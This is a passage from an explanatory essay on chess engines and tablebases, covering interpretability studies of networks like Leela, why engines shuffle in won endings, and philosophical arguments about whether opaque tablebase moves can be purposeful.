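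Jenner and colleagues measured confidence in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that Leela gives the correct move. Patching the square where White's next move would land, such as h4 in the example, at the tenth layer lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50 percent down to 13 percent. Among the other squares, excluding the one where the first move lands and the one they had changed, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, enough to take 50 percent down to about 37 percent.

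Three further experiments showed more of how the network uses this information:

- One attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often linked the landing square of White's next move to that of the first. It has 4,096 connections, one for each ordered pair of squares. Cutting this one connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 together.
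- Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. The researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information from the landing square of White's next move. In 60 percent of the puzzles they tested, the log odds fell by at least 1.5.
- A probe that knew where the first move landed could predict where White's next move would land with 92 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe on a network with random weights reached 15 percent.

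This is good evidence that Leela looks ahead to its own next move when choosing the current one, at least in puzzles like these. It doesn't show that Leela compares several lines, as a search does, and Jenner and colleagues could not fully explain the computation. They also selected the puzzles in a way that favoured finding look-ahead. In 83 percent of them, Black's reply lands on the square White has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest.

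A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), uses the same version of Leela, so it cannot show whether other networks also look ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) states in its subtitle that "learned priors override look-ahead" in a chess network. Priors are tendencies, learned in training, to treat certain moves as good. If they can override look-ahead, a network may compute the right continuation and still play a different move, so finding look-ahead inside a network does not prove that it produced a given move.

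### Human concepts in other chess transformers

Researchers have also looked for human concepts in transformers, which are built differently from AlphaZero's network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (NeurIPS 2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues probed an 18-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They tested six concepts, including knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away) and control of the centre.

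In early layers, their best method recognised clear examples of these concepts with 80 to 85 percent accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy typically fell to between 50 and 65 percent, where 50 percent is no better than guessing. The paper concludes that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations". This goes further than the evidence, because McGrath and colleagues had seen similar drops in AlphaZero and could not tell whether the information was gone or only harder to read. The last layers have to produce a move, which may no longer require representing why a position is good.

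Lomasov and colleagues also used Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. This makes memorised openings useless, but ideas such as controlling the centre still apply. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. The table shows how accurate the best method was on each kind of position after training on standard chess.

| Concept | Standard chess, percent | Chess960, percent | Drop, points |
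|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 6.8 |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 8.8 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2 | 72.9 | 4.3 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 11.2 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 7.1 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 11.1 |

The paper describes the drop as 10 to 20 percent and interprets it as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. Its results show smaller drops, from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three methods, averaging about 7.6. With 40 positions per concept, each figure could easily be off by several points. The probe may also account for part of the drop, since it was trained on standard positions and could have learned features that merely tend to accompany a concept there. Accuracy above 70 percent on shuffled positions suggests that much of what the probe learned still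 applies to them.

More recent studies break activations down into features, which are patterns that a training procedure finds without being given a list of human concepts. Researchers then look at the positions where a feature is strongest and try to work out what it detects. *Chessformer* (2026) does this for Maia-3, a network that predicts human moves. Many of its features respond to tactics such as forks, where one piece attacks two others at once. The researchers could not interpret some other features from whole positions, but could once they saw which squares activated them, so a feature that looks meaningless may only need to be displayed differently.

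Deciding what a feature means takes judgement, so *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) tests proposed meanings against explicit chess rules. It also had three players, one rated only a little above 1000, score how consistent and complex the features seemed.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes work by Litman on a small version of Maia-3, in which a single attention head helps to suppress "aimless" knight moves, making the network less likely to choose them. If this is right, it would be interesting to test the head on White's correct knight move into the corner in the 262-move mate. If the head suppressed that move too, it would be detecting moves that usually look aimless, even when they have a purpose.

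### How few of the positions are endgames

None of the four main studies reports how many of its positions are endgames, and two of them deliberately left some endgame material out.

| Study | Positions | Endgames |
|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | About 100,000 per concept for training, from human games | Included, but not counted separately |
| Schut and colleagues | 52 puzzle attempts before teaching and 51 after | Positions with known solutions, such as those in tablebases, removed by hand |
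| Jenner and colleagues | About 22,500 puzzles | No count in the main text |
| Lomasov and colleagues | Six themes from a set of 1,500 positions, and 240 from Chess960 | Endgame-specific themes excluded |

Schut and colleagues removed tablebase positions because they considered them trivial, since anyone can look up the answer. That makes sense for a study of new concepts, but the grandmasters therefore never saw positions in which a proved win has no known explanation. The preprint includes a few late positions. In one, AlphaZero plays a pawn move that forces an immediate draw, which a grandmaster called the worst drawing move in practice because it gives the opponent no chance to make a mistake. Like Thompson's program, AlphaZero values all draws equally, so the move has no deep plan behind it.

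AlphaZero also had little chance to learn wins like the record lines. McGrath and colleagues' version stopped its training games after 512 plies, and the 262-move mate takes 523. The network's input includes a counter for the fifty-move rule, under which all the record wins are draws. Even a perfect account of AlphaZero's concepts might therefore contain nothing about how to win these endgames.

In their look-ahead experiments, Jenner and colleagues showed that Leela uses information about a move two plies after the current one, a tiny fraction of the length of the 549-move mate. A network could play parts of such a win by recognising good positions without looking far ahead, but these experiments don't test that possibility.

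The studies show that a move can look wrong to a grandmaster and still have a reason the grandmaster understands after seeing a few lines of analysis. They also show that researchers can recover some of what a network has learned, even though nobody programmed it in. Neither result establishes whether a particular strange move can be explained in these ways. An engine can also play aimless-looking moves in a won position because nothing in its training rewards a quick win.

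A more direct experiment would train a network on the tablebase for a long endgame, such as KRNKNN, to predict the number of moves to mate. Researchers could then look for features that change steadily during a win and check them against the whole table. If a few such features predicted the number of moves well, and players could learn to see them, players should get better at Krabbé's task of putting positions in order. If the network predicted accurately but only through thousands of small features, it would be a compressed copy of the table and would explain no more than the table does.

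## Engine moves that look aimless and really make no progress

Every White move in the record tablebase lines brings mate closer, even though the moves look aimless. Engines also play moves that look aimless, but some of these make no progress.

### When every move wins

Suppose an engine picks the move with the best chance of winning, and five moves all score 99.9 percent. One leads to mate in ten and the others take longer, but the scores don't distinguish the fast one from the rest. The same tie may occur again on the engine's next turn.

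The recurrence behind a tablebase prevents this lack of progress by adding 1 for every ply, so a player who follows it cannot return to an earlier position. A chance of winning includes no count of plies, so a player who maximizes it can move among positions with a 99.9 percent chance for as long as the rules allow, and each move will still be a best move by that measure.

A rough model shows how much choosing at random among equally rated moves can delay mate. In king and rook against king, mate is never more than 16 moves away. Suppose it is ten moves away, and each turn the engine picks at random among five equally rated moves. One brings mate a move closer, one pushes it a move further away (or changes nothing if it is already 16 away), and three leave the distance unchanged. The engine then needs 575 moves on average to give mate.

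Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, describe this problem in a Google DeepMind network that plays chess without search. They trained it to predict how Stockfish 16 rates each legal move, after converting Stockfish's scores into chances of winning:

win percentage = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208c))

Here c is the player's lead in hundredths of a pawn. The percentages fall into 128 equal bins, and every forced mate counts as 100 percent, whatever its length. By this formula, the top bin starts at a lead of about 13 pawns, so a lead that large shares a bin with mate in two and mate in twenty.

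In one game against a person, a small version of the network could have forced mate in three with a knight check on h6. It gave check on d6 instead, which mates in five. This would delay mate by only two moves if the network kept to that mate, but it has no record of its earlier moves and may start a different mate each turn. Ruoss and colleagues point out that small risks add up over the extra moves. If every move had a 0.1 percent chance of losing the win, a hundred unnecessary moves would lose almost one win in ten.

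The remedy uses Stockfish, an engine that searches, to finish won games for a network built to play without search. When the network's top five moves all score above 99 percent, the program checks this with Stockfish and then plays whichever of the five Stockfish ranks first.

Ruoss and colleagues' largest network was rated 2895 on Lichess against people but only 2299 against other programs. They suggest that indecision may be part of the reason, since people tend to resign lost positions while programs play on. They also give two other explanations, so the gap doesn't measure how much indecision lowers the network's rating.

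### A rook ending won with one move to spare

Leela Chess Zero also played this way. Oliver Brausch, who wrote the engine OliThink, posted a game from May 2020 in the forum discussion *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*. Leela, playing White against Stockfish 11, had a knight and a pawn against a lone king. It promoted the pawn to a rook instead of a queen, and eight moves later let Black's king take the knight for nothing. It then gave mate with king and rook on move 192, its 49th move since that capture. One move later, Black could have claimed a draw under the fifty-move rule.

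Stockfish recorded how far away it thought mate was, which makes it possible to follow Leela's progress.

| After move | Leela's score for itself, in pawns | Moves to mate, by Stockfish's count |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 41.5 | 14 |
| 155 | 25.5 | 15 |
| 165 | 15.4 | 14 |
| 175 | 12.9 | 15 |
| 180 | 10.1 | 11 |
| 185 | 14.5 | 6 |
| 190 | 128.0 | 2 |

The count of moves to mate comes from a search and is not exact. Just after the knight was captured, it reached 21, which is impossible in this ending. But the lack of progress is clear enough. Between moves 146 and 175, the count stayed between 12 and 15 while White's king wandered from g7 to c2 and back up to a6. Leela then took 17 moves to deliver a mate that Stockfish had estimated at 15.

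Leela could evidently win this ending quickly, so its aimless moves did not come from a lack of skill. The fifty-move rule probably put an end to them. As the limit approached, slow lines in Leela's search began to end in draws, so its candidate moves no longer scored equally. Leela's score fell while the material on the board stayed the same, which fits this explanation. Brausch had noticed the same pattern in other games, where Leela gave pieces away in won endings and played well once a fifty-move draw was near.

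### How Leela's developers responded

Brausch's game used version 0.24.1. Six days earlier, Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) had announced support for a "moves left head", an extra output that predicts how much longer the game will last. The developers hoped it would make the search take shorter routes to a win and reduce "shuffling".

They had some reason for caution. That April, 123 (2020) opened a forum discussion with *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* In it, Dietrich Kappe, who trained special endgame networks for Leela, said its results were already good and only the style was ugly. Another participant recalled that an earlier attempt to make the endgames look better had made Leela less effective.

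The settings in Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* show how the developers limited that risk. Leela scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Once a score passes 0.8, the search adds a bonus for moves that should shorten the game, or for moves that should lengthen it if the position is lost. The bonus grows with the number of moves saved, up to a default maximum of 0.03. If the bonus were 0.002 per move, for example, saving ten moves would add 0.02 and saving thirty would add the maximum of 0.03, before a further adjustment for how certain the win is. A faster move therefore cannot rank above one that scores more than 0.03 higher.

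The threshold of 0.8 is fairly recent. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Releases*, the default was 0 until version 0.30. In the season 21 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, Leela ran with a maximum bonus of 0.1, more than three times the present default. The documentation gives 0.00 as the default bonus for each move saved, probably a small number rounded down, since a true zero would switch the bonus off.

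So a current version of Leela mildly prefers quick wins, based on an estimate of the game's length, but can still choose a slower one. When Stockfish's search finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves, so mate in three ranks above mate in five. According to the release notes for Stockfish 17.1, the engine has, since the previous version, displayed the full line to mate as soon as it announces one. Both features help only when the search has found the mate.

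### Wins beyond the search

An engine can also drift because it hasn't detected that it is winning. In the ChessBase example, from a game at the 1998 World Under-18 Championship, Black had a forced mate in 370 moves. The engine found the winning rook move but rated Black only slightly better. It had tables for up to six pieces, so it could have proved the win only by searching far enough to reach a won six-piece position. Otherwise, it chooses among positions that all look slightly better for Black, based on small differences in its evaluation. ChessBase expects an engine in this state to shuffle for a hundred moves, but doesn't give a game in which one did.

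Engines can also fail to find much shorter wins. In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2022) tested Stockfish 14 and Leela on Plaskett's Puzzle, a composed position that several grandmasters failed to solve at a 1987 tournament before Mikhail Tal solved it. White starts with a knight check on f6 and, in the corrected version, mates in 15 moves (29 plies).

At a depth of 30 plies, Stockfish evaluated the original version as winning for Black and did not rank the knight check among its five best moves. It found the mate in the corrected version only at about depth 40. The stated depth is nominal because Stockfish searches moves that look poor less thoroughly, and this win involves giving up a knight when White is already behind in material.

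Leela didn't find the mate even after examining 60 million positions. It spent 92 percent of them on a different knight move and 0.36 percent on the winning one. Maharaj and colleagues think the moves-left estimate, which is meant to stop aimless play in won positions, was partly responsible. In their view, Leela evaluated every move as losing, so it concentrated on the one estimated to prolong the game most. When they played the first move for it, Leela found the mate after about 5.5 million positions, whereas Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point.

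An engine's score can stay high even when there is no win to find, so a high score that lasts is not evidence of progress. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, describes a game against Stockfish in which Leela reached a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break. Stockfish rated its own position at +7 after searching 11 billion positions. A score of +3 normally means a better than 99 percent chance of winning, and Stockfish's score stayed above that for over a hundred moves, but the game was drawn.

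It is just as easy to mistake progress for shuffling. ChessBase also shows an eight-piece win in which White's king takes 129 moves to travel through h6 down to f2. The king then goes back up through h6 and crosses to the other side of the board, where White finally wins a bishop on move 273. The tablebase shows that the whole walk is needed against the best defence, although someone who saw the king return to h6 would reasonably conclude that White was shuffling.

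### A queen for a pawn

Tablebases can also produce strange moves when a program uses DTZ, which counts moves only up to the next capture, pawn move or mate. In one example, White has a king on b2, queen on g4 and rook on a6, Black has a king on h7 and pawn on g7, and it is White's move.

White can mate in two. The queen checks on h5, the black king has to go to g8, and the rook mates on a8. That gives the check a DTZ of 2. The queen can also take the pawn on g7, forcing the black king to recapture. White is left with king and rook against king, which still wins but can take 16 more moves. This capture has a DTZ of 1, so a program that minimises DTZ plays it instead of the mate in two.

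Delays arise in a similar way. If White has one pawn about to promote and another on a2, promoting the first pawn and pushing the a-pawn one square both have a DTZ of 1, provided the position stays won. The table ranks the two moves equally, so a program may push the a-pawn several times before it promotes the other pawn. Defence by DTZ can look just as odd. The program will allow mate in five to avoid losing a pawn on move two, even if it could have survived another forty moves without the pawn.

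Leela has a setting that restricts it to the winning moves with the shortest DTZ. Leela Chess Zero describes this as playing faster "but not necessarily optimally", and leaves it off by default. Based on that description, the setting would force Leela to take the pawn in the example. With the setting off, Leela can play slower winning moves even when it has the tables. A user complained in *Leela endgame training?* that an early version played a basic queen ending "in a completely aimless manner" with Syzygy tables available. In *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, the user MOBMAT suggested that tables giving the true distance to mate would make such play less noticeable.

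Giving up the queen this way is progress of a sort, unlike Leela's aimless rook moves, because a game can contain only a limited number of captures and pawn moves.

### Perfect play that rarely wins

Drawn positions have no distance to checkmate to reduce, so a player can avoid every move that worsens the result without making the game difficult for its opponent. If chess is a draw with best play, as most experts believe, a player with a complete table for all 32 pieces could pick at random among the drawing moves and never lose. It would win only if its opponent made a mistake, and random moves do little to provoke one.

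Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan fitted a formula for amateur blunders to endgames. Under this formula, an amateur has about an 86 percent chance of blundering at least once in thirty decisions if half of the legal moves are blunders. The chance falls to about 20 percent if random play simplifies the game until only one move in ten is a blunder.

Such a player might draw nearly all its games against grandmasters, so its rating would settle close to theirs. Stockfish can lose in principle, but it would regularly beat the same opponents and be rated much higher.

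Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* makes a similar point with rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses each option at random with equal probability can't be exploited, but also gains no advantage over someone who always picks rock. A less cautious player would beat that opponent every time by playing paper.

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) once gave up its queen in a tournament game, in a position that was apparently drawn both before and after the move. In a forum discussion, Warren D. Smith argued that this was no mistake against a perfect opponent but threw away reasonable winning chances against a fallible one. He proposed training Leela against weaker opponents too. Instead, version 0.30 later added a setting that makes Leela play more aggressively against opponents expected to be weaker.

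### Telling progress from drift

A king that returns to h6 may be partway through a forced win or making no progress, and watching the moves won't show which. Three tests can help distinguish the two cases.

Where a tablebase exists, the number of wasted moves is the number of moves played minus the fall in the distance to mate. In the record lines it is zero by construction. In Leela's rook ending, by Stockfish's count, about 30 moves were wasted between moves 146 and 175, and only two from there to mate. The wrong measure can make a good move look bad. Taking the pawn on g7 looks like a blunder by distance to mate but is the best move by DTZ, the distance to the next capture or pawn move.

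A player who makes aimless moves may win only because the opponent errs, so the tester should try other replies from the same positions, including the tablebase's best. To pass, the player must force mate against every defence within a stated number of moves, not just keep the position won. Without a tablebase, the tester can try only some defences, so a pass doesn't prove that the player can force mate, though a failure is still informative.

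If a program chooses moves for their effect on a goal, changing the goal should change the moves, at least where the two goals conflict. In the example with the pawn on g7, switching from DTZ to distance to mate replaces the queen capture with a check on h5. A tester could try this with Leela by setting the moves-left bonus to zero and then to 0.1. The test needs a control because, as Maharaj and colleagues note, an engine's results vary slightly when it runs on several processor threads. If two runs with the same setting differ as much as two runs with different settings, the tester can't attribute the difference to the change of goal.

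Moves that stay the same whether the goal is a capture or mate are harder to interpret, because the same moves can lead to both. In KRNKNN, the line that aims for a capture and the line that aims for mate share their first 205 White moves, all of which make progress towards both goals.

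## Whether moves without an explanation can still have a purpose

A program can check whether a tablebase move makes progress by comparing two numbers, and in the record lines every White move does. Strong players still cannot explain most of those moves. The argument that a strategy can have a purpose without having an explanation goes like this:

1. A program selected White's moves for their effect on reaching mate.
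2. The moves reach mate against every defence.
3. Experts cannot say what the single moves are for.
4. So a strategy can be purposeful and opaque at the same time.

A move is purposeful here if something selected it because it helps reach a stated goal, whatever the opponent replies. It is opaque if an expert can neither state its function nor use that function to predict what comes next.

### Testing the premises

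Nobody chose the moves one at a time. In the 262-move mate, White's knight goes to h8 only because no other move leads to a position with a lower number. The argument uses "selected" in this sense.

Whether a move has a purpose depends on the exact goal, though. Haworth's percentages for the 549-move line showed that a slower move would often win too. On those turns, White needs the fastest move only if the goal is to mate as soon as possible. Where several moves are equally fast, choosing one over the others serves no purpose.

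The proof by induction shows that the strategy forces checkmate against every defence, provided that the table contains no errors and the players ignore the fifty-move rule. The strategy it applies to is the whole table, not a single printed line of moves.

The claim that experts cannot explain these moves is the weakest. It rests mainly on Krabbé's reports, and he overstated it, since some of the moves have ordinary explanations. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a few endgames contain long stretches of play that nobody is known to have explained.

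An expert with a tablebase can always say that a move brings mate one move closer, but this is equally true of every other White move in the line, so it doesn't help the expert find the next one.

With these corrections the conclusion follows, because one example is enough to show that something is possible. The two definitions are also consistent with it, since one concerns how the moves came about and the other what a player can do with them. A critic can still reject the definition of purpose and insist that a purpose must belong to someone.

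### Why luck is not a rival explanation

Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of White's legal moves keep to the shortest path at every turn. A player who moves at random then stays on that path for 262 moves with probability

(1/2)^262 ≈ 10^−79

One half is much too high. If White had 20 legal moves each time and only one was fastest, the probability would be about 10^−341.

A player choosing moves at random could win without taking the shortest path, but on about 72 turns in the 549-move line, only one move keeps the win. Even if White had just one alternative on each of those turns and made no mistakes on the others, the chance of keeping the win throughout would be 2^−72, or about 2 in 10^22.

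Random play is very unlikely to explain the record wins, even though people picked them for their length. With one random attempt from each of the 3.8 trillion legal six-piece positions, and the same generous odds, the expected number of 262-move successes would be about 5 × 10^−67.

The calculation shows that something selected the moves, but it doesn't identify the goal, since White's first 205 moves in KRNKNN are the same whether the goal is a capture or mate. An observer also needs a tablebase to make the calculation, because the moves don't look like part of a shortest path. Anyone who knows how programs build the tables doesn't need the calculation, because the recurrence they use includes the selection.

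### Whose purpose it is

A finished tablebase only stores results, so it may seem odd to say its moves have a purpose. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an old, reflexive objection that software cannot have goals and that the goal belongs solely to the human operator. The paper accepts this objection for calculators and compilers but not for AI agents, and a tablebase looks much more like a calculator than an AI agent.

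In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued more generally that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation and still differ in intelligence because they process information differently. He imagined a machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would, but by looking up stored replies. A later response to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. This dispute doesn't need to be settled for the chess argument, which includes no claim that a tablebase is intelligent.

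It does need an account of purpose that doesn't depend on an inner life. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, offered one, using a chess computer as his example. An opponent could try to predict the computer's moves in three ways:

- The physical stance traces the electrical signals through the machine.
- The design stance follows the instructions in its program.
- The intentional stance assumes that the machine has certain information and goals, then works out the most reasonable move.

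The best chess computers of the time were already too complex for anyone to predict their moves in practice from their circuits or programs, so an opponent did best to treat the machine as a rational player. Dennett held that this was a practical decision. Treating the machine this way worked regardless of its origin or whether it was conscious, and calling its goals "desires" did not change the predictions.

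This answer fits a tablebase less well. Someone with a copy can use the design stance and predict every move by looking it up (apart from choices between equally fast ones). The intentional stance is a poor way to predict single moves. Dennett warned that it may fail when the observer is worse than the machine at finding the best move, and Krabbé was in that position. He knew White's goal but couldn't use it to predict White's next move. Someone who knows the goal can still predict, without a copy of the table, that the game will end in mate.

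*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) turned Dennett's idea into a comparison between describing a system as a device, by its response to each input, and describing it as an agent, by its goal. If both descriptions fit the behaviour equally well, the simpler one is more probable. Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than a wish to reach the ground does. AlphaGo's policy network, which picks Go moves without searching ahead, is better described as an agent, because its weights are a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers but its goal is easy to state.

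By this test, a tablebase is clearly better described as an agent only if long computations count against a description. The table has up to trillions of entries, while the rules of chess and the goal fit on a few pages, which seems to favor the agent description. But the program that builds the table is also short, and it could serve as the device description. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that if device descriptions can be programs of any running time, describing an agent as a device adds at most a fixed amount of length.

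*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a stricter test. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A thermostat fails this test because, if someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the paper counts the thermostat and the process that created it, together, as an agent. It treats a trained program the same way if the program's behaviour is frozen.

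The same experiment works on a tablebase. Suppose the rules changed so that giving stalemate won the game. In the earlier bishop and knight example, moving the knight to a6 right away gives stalemate. The old table would still avoid that move and mate in three moves. A table built under the new rule would play the knight move.

Part of the objection is therefore right. The stored table by itself has no purpose in this stricter sense, and there is no basis for saying that it wants mate or plans the king's long walks. The purpose belongs to the computation that built the table and to the people who set the goal. But Thompson chose the goal for his queen against rook table and still could not explain its moves to Berliner and Day. If the purpose was his, then a person can have a purpose, and a method certain to achieve it, without understanding the steps.

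### Measuring goal-directedness

Dennett's idea also underlies a numerical measure. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score how well the assumption of a goal predicts a system's choices. They call the score maximum entropy goal-directedness, and the calculation has three steps:

1. State the goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a value.
2. For every level of success the system could reach, construct a model player that achieves that level and otherwise chooses as randomly as possible.
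3. Find the model player that best predicts the system's actual choices. The score is the logarithm of the probability it gives those choices, on average, minus the same figure for a player choosing entirely at random.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best model player scores −0.50 and random choice scores −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. So does one that always goes away from it, because the measure detects that the cheese matters to the choice but doesn't distinguish seeking it from avoiding it.

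If half the legal moves at each turn keep to the shortest path to mate, each White move that does so adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the score. Over 262 moves the total is about 182. This is the earlier chance calculation in logarithmic form, since e^182 is about 10^79. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the player is goal-directed rather than random.

The score depends on how the goal is described. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small simulated world where an agent succeeded by reaching any goal square, and they varied the number of goal squares from one to four. An agent that behaved perfectly scored lower when there were more goal squares, because success at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. White's moves in the 549-move line would likewise score lower if the goal were to win eventually than if it were to mate as soon as possible.

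The goal must also be something other than playing the moves themselves. Otherwise any list of moves, however bad, would have a purpose, because playing it would achieve the goal of playing that list. Checkmate meets this requirement because the rules of chess define it independently of the moves that lead to it.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such score can be objective. One reason they give is that goals can be more or less specific, such as winning a tennis match within a certain number of minutes or just winning it. Another is that a second agent can make the calculation intractable, since each agent must model what the other will do.

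Both difficulties are smaller in a solved endgame. In the 549-move line, White could usually have won more slowly, so White consistently choosing the fastest move is evidence for the narrower goal of winning as fast as possible. The opponent's replies add little difficulty because the table already contains the best reply to every move.

In another of their examples, a mouse wandering in a maze with no cheese is indistinguishable from one looking for cheese, since every route is equally good. Similarly, when every legal move in a chess position draws, the choice of move gives no evidence of a goal.

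*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also sets out when behaviour is enough to identify a goal. The observer must see everything relevant and be able to design test situations, and the agent must act optimally and keep the same goal in those situations. Few systems meet these conditions, but a tablebase comes close, because an observer can set up any position it covers.

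Some researchers want to look inside the system instead. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) bases its measure partly on a policy's internal workings. This could help with a neural engine, but a tablebase contains only stored results.

None of these measures shows that a goal is the system's own. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) examines only what it means to treat something as if it were an agent, and finds that there is usually more than one reasonable way to do so. For tablebases, the recurrence that produced them is better evidence about the goal.

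### Play without subgoals

A player who asks what a move is for usually wants to know its subgoal, such as trapping a piece or driving the king to the edge. Griffiths (2020) argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that people form subgoals because they have limited computation. A system with enough computation could plan all the way to the final goal and would not need subgoals.

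Griffiths's clearest example is the Rubik's cube. Computers have found the shortest solution from every starting arrangement, and none takes more than 20 moves. These solutions have little underlying structure and are stored in a huge lookup table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, but their methods go through stages, such as finishing one side, and fit in a short booklet. Griffiths gives the same explanation for Go experts who found an AI system's play alien because they could not identify the goals behind particular moves.

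If this is right, Krabbé may have found no plan in the 549-move mate because it has none. The only explanation for each move would be that it is on the shortest path to mate.

However, Krabbé also noticed that Stiller's lines "vaguely resemble chess after all", because White plays first for a capture and not directly for mate. In the longest KRBKNN win, for example, White trades the bishop for a knight, wins the other knight and then mates, and any player could state these goals.

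Knowing these goals doesn't make the play much clearer, because the first one is 223 moves away. A subgoal saves calculation only if the player can see how to reach it. The list of goals for bishop and knight worked because each goal could be reached in a few moves. In KRNKNN, aiming for the capture doesn't even change White's moves for most of the line.

This doesn't refute Griffiths's argument, because he claims only that a player with enough computation doesn't need subgoals. But moves computed without subgoals can still have an explanation. The table for king and queen against king comes from the same recurrence, which uses no subgoals, yet players can easily explain how to win that ending. The lack of subgoals in the computation therefore can't be the whole reason some endgames are opaque.

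### Predicting the result without the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky says he cannot predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. If asked to guess a move, he would choose the one that looked best to him, and he would guess the same for a weaker grandmaster. He can still test his belief that Kasparov is the better player, because it implies that Kasparov will win the game. Similarly, someone whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can predict the destination but not the turns.

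A tablebase allows a stronger prediction than Kasparov's past results do, because he could still have a bad day. Someone who knows that the tablebase lists a position as mate in 262 can be certain that White, playing from the table, will give mate within 262 moves, even if every move is a surprise.

Some readers of the essay objected that something can reach a predictable end by an unpredictable route without having a goal. One gave the example of a pinball, which bounces unpredictably but always ends up in the hole. Another, in *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, pointed out that nobody can predict a single coin toss, but that close to half of many tosses will be heads.

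A forced mate is easy to distinguish from a predictable result in coin tossing. We can safely predict between 450 and 550 heads in 1,000 tosses because about 99.9 percent of all possible sequences fall in that range, whereas almost no random sequence of moves produces mate in the predicted number of moves against the best defence.

The pinball is a better objection, since the hole is a small target. One reply was that water under gravity never flows uphill a little to flow down a lot later. A ball that rolls into a dip stays there. In the record lines, White's pieces often seem to go backwards by any measure a player can see, yet they still reach mate. If Black blocks one route, the table contains another.

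Another reader thought this was unremarkable. A person who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees can predict the temperature of the room, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather. The objection is fair, because a predictable result from unpredictable steps is evidence that something selects the steps to produce the result, but a mechanism as simple as a thermostat can do this.

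### Opaque to whom, and for how long

The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined opacity relative to an observer and a time. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) explains that a process is opaque to someone who does not know all its relevant elements at a given time. It is essentially opaque if practical limits on time, money and computing power make it impossible for that person to know them. Better tools can therefore make some essentially opaque systems understandable.

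A move can be opaque to one observer and clear to another. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes this point about systems that are understandable in principle, but not to users who lack the necessary abilities. Similarly, a beginner who watches a grandmaster mate with bishop and knight doesn't understand moves that are clear to the grandmaster.

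No one can yet explain some other moves, including those in the long wins in KRNKNN and KQNKRBN. An explanation can come later, as it did for some moves when Hawkins pointed out the rook's win that Müller had missed. The winning moves would have worked just as well before then, because their effect on the result did not depend on anyone's explanation.

Moves would be opaque in principle if no person could ever understand them. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) quotes a paper in which Humphreys and Ramón Alvarado ask whether some representations that machines learn are "permanently unknowable". Nobody has shown that the moves in any chess endgame are opaque in this sense.

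It is unknown whether the moves in a chess tablebase follow a rule that a person could apply at the board. Almost all conceivable large tables have no short rule behind them, because there are far more ways to fill a large table than there are short rules. This doesn't prove that some tablebase moves have no explanation, because a tablebase is generated by a short program and so isn't a typical table.

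Humphreys's definition also misses part of what makes the record lines puzzling. Anyone can learn the rules of chess and the marking procedure, and can check any entry against its neighbours. Even if Krabbé had checked every position in the 549-move line this way, he would still have had no idea what connects one move with the next twenty. Beisbart (2021) argues in *Opacity thought through* that the definition is too narrow for computer simulations, and it seems too narrow for tablebases as well.

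The moves need only be opaque so far for the argument about purpose to work. If someone published a workable method for KRNKNN tomorrow, White's moves would stop being opaque, but they would still have been both opaque and purposeful from 1991 until then.

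## What the chess case shows about other AI systems

Writers on AI mostly mention these endgames when they ask what people would see if a system far more capable than humans pursued a goal in the world. The record wins suggest that people might understand very little of what they saw. But a tablebase has guarantees that most AI systems lack, and writers who draw on the strangeness of its moves can easily assume that other systems have those guarantees too.

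### Elegant, stupid or incomprehensible
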